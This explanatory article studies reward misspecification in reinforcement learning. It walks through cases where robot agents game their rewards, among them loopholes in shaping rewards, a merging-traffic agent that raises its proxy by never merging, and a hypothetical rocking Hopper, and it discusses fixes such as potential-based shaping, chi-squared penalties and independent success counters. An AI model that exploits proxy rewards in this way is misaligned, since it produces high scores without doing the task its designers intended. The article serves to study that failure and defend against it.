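Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a speed reward with human judgement more directly. They trained the suite's Cheetah to run using 100 comparisons between short clips. The researchers made the choices in one version, and in the other a *scripted teacher*, a program, picked whichever clip scored higher on the hand-written reward. The Cheetah trained on human choices moved more naturally than the one trained on the program's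 choices, which often moved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over.

In one pair of clips, the Cheetah stands still in the first and lies down while drifting slightly forwards in the second. Hu and colleagues expect a person to reject the second, since lying down is a poor start to a run, but the scripted teacher preferred it. The difference in reward can be tiny. In a clip of 50 steps, a robot sliding at 0.1 m/s earns half a point in total and a stationary robot earns nothing. The teacher reports only which clip it prefers, so this choice counts as much as one between a fast run and a fall.

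Errors in the learned reward could have encouraged some of the Cheetah's rolling, so the speed formula may not be the only cause. The agent trained on a neural network's rough approximation of the formula, learned from 100 scripted answers. With that many answers, Hu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 653, while agents trained directly on the reward averaged 812. Hu and colleagues publish frames and videos but no count of how often each agent rolled over.

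The return of 812 corresponds to an average speed of about 8 m/s, and the reward keeps rising until 10 m/s. Unlike the one-legged Walker, these Cheetahs could therefore still earn more by moving faster. A slow slide would earn a low reward, but a fast roll might not.

A posture term would help with the Cheetah. The reward for the suite's Walker already includes one, and that Walker stayed upright as required but walked on one leg.

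### Rewards that are flat near their target

A reward can mention exactly the right quantity and still fail to control it. Robots that follow commands usually earn a reward for matching a target velocity. A common formula is

exp(−v² ÷ σ²)

where v is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity, and σ sets how forgiving the reward is. It gives a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 when the match is perfect and falls smoothly towards 0. Designers like it because it is smooth and can't produce extreme values.

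When the command is to stand still, v is the speed at which the robot drifts. With σ = 0.5, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s earns exp(−0.04 ÷ 0.25) = exp(−0.16), or about 0.85, compared with 1 for standing still. Bora's humanoid, trained with this formula, crept forward whenever its command was zero.

The cause is that the reward curve is flat at its peak, where v = 0. For small drifts, the lost reward is approximately v² ÷ σ², so halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose that stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier, giving a small benefit proportional to the drift. Close to zero, a benefit proportional to v is larger than a loss proportional to v², so some drift is better than none.

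To fix this, Bora subtracts a penalty of λ × |v| only when the command is to stand still. Like the advantage from drifting, this penalty is proportional to the drift speed, so even a slight drift reduces the reward. If λ is larger than the advantage per metre per second, a robot at rest earns more than one that drifts slightly.

In the table below, easier balance is worth an arbitrary 0.5 points per metre per second, and λ is 1.5, the value Bora used. The other columns are in points per step.

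| Drift (m/s) | Gain from easier balance | Loss on the curve | Net, curve alone | Linear penalty | Net, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.002 | +0.008 | 0.030 | −0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.010 | +0.015 | 0.075 | −0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.039 | +0.011 | 0.150 | −0.139 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.048 | 0.300 | −0.348 |

With the curve alone, the best policy drifts at about 0.06 m/s and gains about 0.016 points a step. That is tiny, but training optimises for even small gains. With the penalty, every drift in the table loses reward. Without it, a drift of 0.2 m/s would be the best choice only if easier balance were worth about 1.36 points per metre per second, and a penalty of 1.5 would prevent even that. These calculations assume that the curve has a weight of 1 in the total reward. Bora doesn't give the actual weight.

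In the simulator, the penalty reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. Bora doesn't report the drift speed before the penalty was added, so how much it improved is unclear. The remaining drift would carry the robot 10 to 40 centimetres in ten seconds. The proof shows only that standing still is better than drifting slightly, and training can fail to find the best policy.

Another option is to narrow the curve. With σ = 0.1, the best drift in the same example falls from 0.06 m/s to 0.0025 m/s. But a robot would then earn almost nothing from the curve at either 0.5 m/s or 0.4 m/s, so early in training it would get no useful signal to slow down. The wide curve with a linear penalty gives guidance at both high and low speeds.

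The quadratic penalty on the waist is also nearly flat around its minimum. It would have kept the joint away from its limit but left it off centre, by an amount that depends on the strength of the side effect.

### What the rule for ending an episode contributes

Gymnasium's reward for the Walker has no explicit penalty for falling, but a fall ends the episode, so the Walker loses the reward from the remaining steps. A Walker that moves at 2 m/s earns about three points per step, so if it falls halfway through, it misses 500 steps and loses about 1,500 points. This termination rule, which is not part of the reward formula, gives a far stronger incentive to stay upright than the one-point bonus.

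Changing the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls also changes the task. Until version 5, Gymnasium gave the Walker its healthy bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. This hardly mattered while a fall ended the episode, but with that rule turned off, a Walker lying on the floor collected the same bonus as one standing up. Version 5 gives the bonus only when the robot is healthy.

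The height limits also have to suit the robot. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, explains how to load models of commercial robots into the standard tasks. For the four-legged ANYmal, its example replaces the Ant's range of 0.2–1.0 metres with 0.48–0.68 metres. Under the old lower limit, an ANYmal could sink to less than half the new minimum height and still count as healthy, so it might learn to crawl. For the small humanoid OP3, the example uses 0.275–0.5 metres, because an OP3 would fail at the first step under the standard Humanoid's range of 1.0–2.0 metres.

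Dharna and colleagues describe how Batra and colleagues removed the height limit from a simulated humanoid in 2024 to see what would happen. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands off the ground. It seemed to glide, and its feet rarely touched the ground.

This surprised the researchers. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They had assumed that both feet could not score 0, because a robot would need to put at least one foot down to walk.

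The experiment shows that the ordinary height limit had excluded a class of movements that would otherwise earn reward for forward speed. It doesn't show that moving on the hips earns more than walking, because the algorithm kept new kinds of movement even when they scored poorly, so a slow gait could be kept just for being different. An evolutionary algorithm had found a similar way of moving for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

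Researchers set these limits largely to make training quicker and easier. As a side effect, the limits rule out bad gaits, but crudely, since a height limit also ends the episode when a humanoid is crawling under an obstacle or trying to get up.

### Whether an odd gait is a fair answer

The defence that a robot did what it was asked works for only some of the cases above. If a designer rewards only speed, a strange but fast gait is a correct solution, and calling it wrong adds a requirement after the fact.

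The humanoid on its hips comes from an experiment in which Batra and colleagues deliberately removed the height limit and asked for every combination of foot contacts, including none. The Farama Foundation describes the standard Humanoid task as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, and the height limit enforces the requirement not to fall.

The one-legged Walker kept its torso high and upright and moved fast enough, which is all the reward measured. This does little harm when comparing algorithms, the benchmark's purpose, because an algorithm that reaches the maximum score has optimised the reward well whatever the gait looks like. The standard robots are not much of a guide to real ones anyway, since the Farama Foundation says that Gymnasium's models date from around 2012 and are not realistic. Problems arise when someone takes the score as evidence that the robot has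 learned to walk normally, or copies the reward into a project where the gait matters.

Irpan's Half-Cheetah is a different case. Sliding on its back was a legitimate way to earn reward, but it was presumably much slower than running, so it was a poor solution even under the reward as written. A Cheetah that rolled faster than it could run would be a better example of a wrong gait that satisfies the reward.

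The humanoid drifted even though it was commanded to stand still. The designer had stated this requirement and included it in the reward, but in a form that barely penalized small violations.

The twisted waist is the hardest case to judge. Nobody had specified a waist angle, and the robot fell less often. But Bora had apparently removed the penalty so that the robot could use its waist to turn. The robot instead kept the waist at its joint limit, where it was no more useful for turning than if it had stayed centred.

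## When a proxy can rise without the task improving

Researchers noticed the one-legged walk and the twisted waist by watching trained robots, but they can find some faults in a reward before training starts. One of the oldest checks applies to *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. If the agent can earn these points by moving in a loop, its return can keep rising while it gets no closer to the goal.

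### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

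Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move along the row loses one point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every move forwards. A forward move now earns two points and a backward move still loses one, so stepping forwards and back again earns one point. An agent that goes straight to the goal collects 106 points, but it could collect an unlimited number by moving back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

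The fix is to also subtract three points for every backward move. Going straight to the goal still earns 106 points, but each forward-and-back detour now loses two.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns its ordinary reward plus

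F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Leaving discounting aside for a moment, the extra rewards over an episode are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total doesn't depend on the route, and a loop that returns to its starting state earns no shaping reward. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that goes on indefinitely, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose where it starts. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and, as Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

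Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change to a reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A shaping reward without a potential may still be harmless in a given environment, but the designer has no general guarantee of this. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards of this kind.

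The guarantee covers only the shaping. If the original reward is wrong, the best policy under it is still wrong, even when a potential makes that policy easier to find. For example, adding a potential to the Walker's reward would leave the one-legged and two-legged gaits tied.

It can also be hard to choose a good potential. The ideal one is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. A rough estimate can be used instead. For example, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, notes that most successes in robot learning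 have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee that potentials provide.

### How rocking could earn backflip reward

OpenAI's backflip formula multiplies the torso's backward rotation speed by a bracket that depends on height, joint power and backward speed. If the bracket were a constant c, the reward over any stretch of an episode would add up to

c × (net backward rotation in radians) ÷ 0.008

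This is a difference in potential, where the potential is the total angle turned so far. A Hopper that rocked backwards by one radian would earn 125c points, then lose them by rocking forwards again. The return would rise only if the robot had turned further backwards by the end of the episode, which is roughly what the designer wanted.

The bracket in the real formula varies, so the two halves of a rocking motion need not cancel. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the robot rocks back by one radian with its torso at 1.25 metres, crouches, rocks forward by one radian at 0.85 metres, and stands up again. Nobody has reported a Hopper earning reward in exactly this way. Its motors drive the joints on the way back, with a joint power of +5 in the formula's units, and brake them on the way forward, at −5. The torso moves at 1 m/s in the direction it is leaning.

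| Part of the bracket | Points while rocking back | Points while rocking forward | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +125.0 | −125.0 | 0 |
| Height | +46.9 | −31.9 | +15.0 |
| Joint power | +62.5 | +62.5 | +125.0 |
| Backward speed | +6.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Total | +240.6 | −88.1 | +152.5 |

The height term adds 15 points (0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.008) because the robot is taller when it rotates the right way. The joint-power term adds much more because it gives reward in both directions. When the robot rotates forward, its rotation speed and joint power are both negative, so their product is positive. The backward-speed term works the same way, and a robot rocking on its foot would trigger it because its torso moves backwards as it leans back.

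Changing height takes time and adds little, so suppose the robot skips the crouch and rocks back and forth twice a second. It would earn about 2,200 points in eight seconds without flipping. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the comparison agent earned 2,064 points with one flip. The calculation assumes that the Hopper could keep up this motion without falling and that the designer has turned off the Farama Foundation's default limit on the torso's tilt. Rocking this gently would earn far less than the direct agent's 19,860 points. More violent rocking could earn far more, but there is no evidence that the direct agent rocked.

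Removing the bracket and rewarding rotation alone would mostly close this loophole. But because the simulator clips speeds at 10 radians per second, a robot could still gain 125 points by rocking back at 10 and lose only 62.5 by rocking forward at 20.

Discounting also lets the proxy rise slightly without the task improving, which is why γ appears in Ng and colleagues' formula. With γ = 0.995, rocking back for 25 steps at 5 radians per second and then forward for 25 steps gives a discounted return of about +14 points, because the gain comes before the loss. Multiplying Φ(s′) by γ removes this advantage exactly, because it subtracts a little reward at each step the agent spends in a state with a high potential.

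A learning agent did discover rocking on a different machine. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a 25-centimetre robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped robot from *Interstellar* that can walk or roll like a wheel. They trained a simulated version with a reward for moving towards a target and staying upright, and added a reward for angular velocity to encourage rolling. When the angular velocity reward outweighed the others, the robot rocked to maximise its angular velocity but made no forward progress. When the reward for heading towards the target dominated, it learned a twisting, frog-like hop.

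Sripada and Warrier don't give the formula for the spin reward. If it had counted backward rotation as negative and used a constant weight, rocking would have earned almost nothing. Rocking probably earned reward because the formula ignored the direction of rotation, or because some other part of the motion made one direction worth more. They also don't report how many training runs ended in rocking.

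Adjusting the rewards never produced proper rolling. Sripada and Warrier achieved it by locking the robot's outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which arranged its legs like the spokes of a wheel. The robot then learned to roll at about 0.51 metres per second, close to the motion they had worked out by hand. They kept the spin reward, but the locked joints prevented most of the other ways of earning it.

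### Pairs of rewards that disagree

A loop is only one way for a proxy and a task to come apart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked the more general question of when a designer can be sure that raising the proxy will never make the true outcome worse. They imagine a true reward function that captures everything the designer wants, and call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

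J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. The two rewards can still be *unhackable* if one policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but both have the same return under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen, the robot may not clean it, but no choice that raises the proxy lowers the true score, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, cleaning only the attic earns a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true score.

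Ignoring differences in value between rooms can be equally risky. A proxy that gives one point for each room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, the proxy can rank a robot with a lower true reward higher, even in the safe case where each room is worth one point and the proxy omits only the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else averages 0.6 on both rewards. One that cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

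Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any pair of proxy and true rewards, the proxy return can rise while the true return falls. Their argument uses a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair, and a reward function defines a direction in which returns increase. If two rewards define different directions, an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make a small change that raises one return and lowers the other. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score.

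The theorem still holds even if we consider only the policies within a small margin of the best, or only the policies that behave almost deterministically. It applies to any set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of its members. Policies trained with TRPO, like those in the backflip experiment, can usually vary in this way.

For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. A reward can then only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally, so if two rewards rank them differently and neither ranks them all equally, their orders are opposite. The same paper applies the definition to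 simulators, calling a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. It found no comparable guarantee for simulators, even with a finite list of policies.

Gandhi and colleagues' three agents form a finite set of policies. The agent that did one flip earned the least reward, and the other two did the same number of flips, so the backflip reward and the flip count are unhackable on this set in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The results show that the reward could rise without more flips, but not that it could rise with fewer.

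Three agents are too few to offer much reassurance, though. If the formula had nothing to do with flips and ranked the agents at random, the one with a single flip would still have come last a third of the time. The theorem suggests that reversals exist among all possible policies, and the rocking robot would be an example if it could keep its balance. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The Hopper's states are continuous, and a reward for completed flips needs some memory of earlier rotation.

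Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any reversal exists, however unlikely training is to reach it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. It also treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although only a high proxy score with a poor true outcome is worrying. A policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true outcome does no harm by existing, and they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest that later work could count only large disagreements, or weight each by its chance of coming up in training.

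### More capable agents find more loopholes

Whether an agent finds a reversal depends on how well it searches. Skalse and colleagues mention a Half-Cheetah, from 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Better optimisation led it to a gait that few people would call running, and it scored far higher than Irpan's Half-Cheetah, which slid along on its back and was stuck with a poor score.

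Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this pattern systematically in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

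| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
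| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell. In four of those five cases, it dropped abruptly at a certain network size, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes *phase transitions*.

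In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. As a made-up example, if ten cars travel at 100 km/h while one waits, the average is about 91 km/h. If the eleventh car merges and everyone slows to 80, the average is 80. The proxy is therefore higher when the car waits, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

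A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen good merging and had little reason to distrust average speed, and extrapolating from those results would not have predicted the change. A robot reward that has produced sensible gaits so far could fail in the same way, since a better algorithm might find a gait that the earlier one missed.

Besides network size, the precision of an agent's control and the length of its training affected the true reward. In the traffic simulator, agents that could control acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement did not lower the true reward as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward eventually fell, after both rewards had risen together for a time.

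The evidence is a limited guide to walking robots. None of Pan and colleagues' tasks involves legged locomotion, and four of the nine proxies did no damage as the networks grew. Adding a shooting penalty in Riverraid even worked well, because larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them survive without flying.

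The "true" rewards are also the researchers' choices. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so the true reward was the expected cost and the proxy was the health risk. Larger networks kept patients safer but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. Many people would prefer that outcome, and it counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues chose cost as the true reward.

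They also checked whether the proxies were bad to begin with. For each trained agent, they ran 30 rollouts and calculated the correlation between proxy and true returns. The correlation was usually strongly positive, even in cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Only the average-speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation.

### Staying where the proxy works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They argue that designers usually have an ordinary range of behaviour in mind and pick a proxy that works well within it. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. Similarly, backward spin is a sensible sign of a backflip when the robot is jumping, but much less so when it is thrashing on the ground.

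They call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*. A reward qualifies as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition avoids a problem with Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which nearly every proxy is hackable. It also excludes rewards that never tracked the task, such as the negative of the true reward.

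Optimisation breaks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward by taking the agent into different states. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so those states barely affect the correlation r, however much the two rewards disagree there. Optimising average speed leads an agent directly to those states.

If the number of backflips is the true reward and the video agent is the base policy, the direct agent was not reward hacking under this definition. Both agents did two backflips, so the outcome was no worse, although the direct agent's extra 16,500 points did not improve it. A viewer who also cared about elegance might score the two agents differently.

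Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve. Write P for the improvement in proxy return over the base policy and T for the improvement in true return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

T ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [ P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. Each state and action has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of time there divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's time, minus one. It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

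For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual state. If the new policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves as before, χ² is about 0.01. Any proxy improvement above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. If the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24, and the proxy has to improve by almost three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement.

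The theorem suggests training the agent to maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²

where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy multiplied by √(1 − r²). The better the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and they update it as the agent trains.

An alternative, standard in training language models, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the actions that two policies would take in the same state. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policies' probabilities. An action that becomes 50 times as likely contributes about 4 to the KL divergence, whereas a ratio of 50 contributes 49 to χ².

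Comparing only actions can also miss gradual drift. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions almost identical to the base policy's, but over many hours the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A robot that leaned back slightly more at every step would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic, COVID and glucose tasks based on those of Pan and colleagues. In their glucose task, the true reward measured health and the proxy put saving money first, roughly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' setup. They also used a small grid world in which a robot is meant to water tomatoes but earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

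| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every task, but adding the χ² penalty made it do better than the base policy in every task. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the agent trained with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the COVID task it achieved only about 11%, and a KL penalty on the states visited did somewhat better, with a score of −10.24. In the tomato task, the agent trained on the proxy beat the one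 trained on the true reward. This shouldn't normally happen, so training on the true reward probably hadn't found the best policy there.

These figures use the best of several strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for each penalty. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way or calculate it from the theorem, because r also depends on the true reward. This is less of a problem for the χ² penalty, which worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions did.

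Penalizing departures from a base policy works only if the base policy can already do the task passably and the proxy is good enough to improve on it. For a backflip, the base policy is the harder requirement. A Hopper moving at random almost never turns all the way over and lands on its foot, so penalizing departures from random movement would discourage the flip as well as the thrashing. A policy that has learned to copy a recorded flip would be a better base.

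## How to count real task completions

Pan and colleagues could tell when a proxy reward had gone wrong because they had written a second, "true" reward to compare it with. Someone training a robot to backflip usually has no second reward, since they would have trained on a trustworthy one if they had it, but they can still count backflips. An independent count needs a written definition of a backflip, a detector or human viewer to apply it, and enough rollouts to make the result reliable.

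### Why a return can't check itself

Training searches for whatever earns a high return, so an agent can score well by exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the task. Researchers usually plot the return over the course of training as a *learning curve*, which rises whether the agent is learning the task or exploiting a loophole.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) reported early examples of this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. One of their test robots was the Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a simulated fluid. It can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly. Of the four training algorithms they compared on the Swimmer, three had lower average returns, at 31, 50 and 107, and the best averaged 214. Anyone who saw only a curve climbing to 130 would think that the robot was learning to swim, and doing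 it better than three of the four algorithms did on average. Videos of the trained policy showed that it was not swimming properly. Similarly, with one algorithm the Hopper learned only to survive the full 1,000 steps, which earned it roughly 1,000 points in survival bonuses.

Henderson and colleagues recommend publishing demonstrations of the trained policy as well as its returns. A video would have shown that the Swimmer was flailing, but it shows only one rollout, and two viewers may disagree about whether a clumsy tumble was a backflip.

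### A definition of a backflip

*Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024) defines task completion as a backward jump in which the robot rotates 360 degrees without touching the ground and lands on its feet in its starting pose.

Other papers on flipping robots use different tests. *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a humanoid's backflip into five phases: stand, crouch, jump, air and land. The robot succeeds if it reaches the landing phase and remains stable. Its height and foot contacts mainly determine the phase, so the test as worded might also accept a jump straight up and down. The reported success rate of more than 90% probably does refer to backflips, because the training rewards backward rotation and the paper's pictures show the robot turning over.

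In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) trained a bicycle-like robot to copy a recorded front flip. They ended an episode if the robot landed too hard, hit the ground with its body, or strayed too far from the recording. In that setting, lasting until the time limit is good evidence of a flip, because a robot that didn't turn over would have strayed too far from the recording and the episode would have ended early. The same test would be useless for a Hopper with no recording to follow, because it could last the full time by standing still.

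### A flip counter, step by step

A short program can count the Hopper's backflips from a recorded rollout. The thresholds below are examples, and researchers should set their own before looking at any results.

1. At every step, record the torso's angle and which parts of the robot are touching the ground.
2. *Unwrap* the angle. Many angle readings jump from 180° to −180° as a body turns over, which hides how far it has gone. Whenever the reading changes by more than 180° in one step, the program adds or subtracts 360° to undo the jump. At 0.008 seconds a step, this works unless the torso spins more than 60 times a second.
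3. Measure the turn. Let θ₀ be the angle when the robot last stood steadily, and θ₁ the angle when it next stands steadily or comes to rest on the ground, with backward rotation positive. The number of full turns is (θ₁ − θ₀ + 30°) ÷ 360°, rounded down. The extra 30° allows for a robot that starts and finishes at slightly different angles.
4. Check that the robot left the ground. At least 270° of each turn must happen while no part of the robot is touching the floor.
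5. Check the landing. The robot must come down on its foot and keep its torso within 30° of upright for half a second, with nothing else touching the ground.

Here are three invented recordings to try it on.

| Recording | Torso angle, start to end | Turned in the air | Upright afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean flip | 0° to 355° | 310° | 2 s |
| Roll on the floor | 0° to 360° | 0° | 2 s |
| Full turn ending in a fall | 0° to 450° | 310° | 0.2 s |

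In the second recording, the robot topples backwards, rolls over its torso and gets up again. In the third, it lands on its foot while still turning quickly, rotates past upright, and ends flat on its back.

The number of flips depends on how many of the checks the program applies.

| What counts as a backflip | Clean flip | Roll | Turn and fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full backward turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
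| A full turn, at least 270° of it in the air | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, then upright for 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, then upright for 0.5 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All 360° in the air, then upright for 0.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the definition, the same three recordings contain between zero and three backflips. The last row applies the definition in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* literally. It excludes even the clean flip, because the robot leaned back a little before its foot left the ground and finished straightening up after it landed. The counter therefore requires 270° of rotation in the air instead of 360°.

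How long the robot must hold its landing is also a choice. A robot that bounces straight from one flip into the next never stands still for half a second, so it would get no credit until it stopped. A shorter hold would be fairer for a task like doing as many flips as possible in eight seconds. Gandhi and colleagues counted flips by hand and would have had to make the same choices, if only implicitly.

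A person should still watch a sample of the clips, including some the program rejected, to catch mistakes in the thresholds. The researchers also have to keep the counter out of training. Once an agent earns reward for satisfying it, the counter becomes another proxy, and the agent may learn a movement that passes all the checks without being a backflip.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose that the robot lands a flip in 9 attempts out of 10. Its true success rate, the one it would show over a very large number of attempts, could be quite far from 90%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values. With a measured rate p from n attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

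centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² )

For 9 successes in 10 attempts, the centre is 0.789 and the half-width is 0.193, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The centre is below 90% because the formula in effect adds about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data. This shifts the centre a lot with ten attempts but hardly at all with a thousand. The interval also narrows as the number of attempts grows.

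| Successes | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

A more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n), works badly here. For 9 out of 10 it gives 71% to 109%, and for 10 out of 10 it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that ten successes prove the robot never fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval for this reason and notes that it remains fairly accurate with as few as three attempts.

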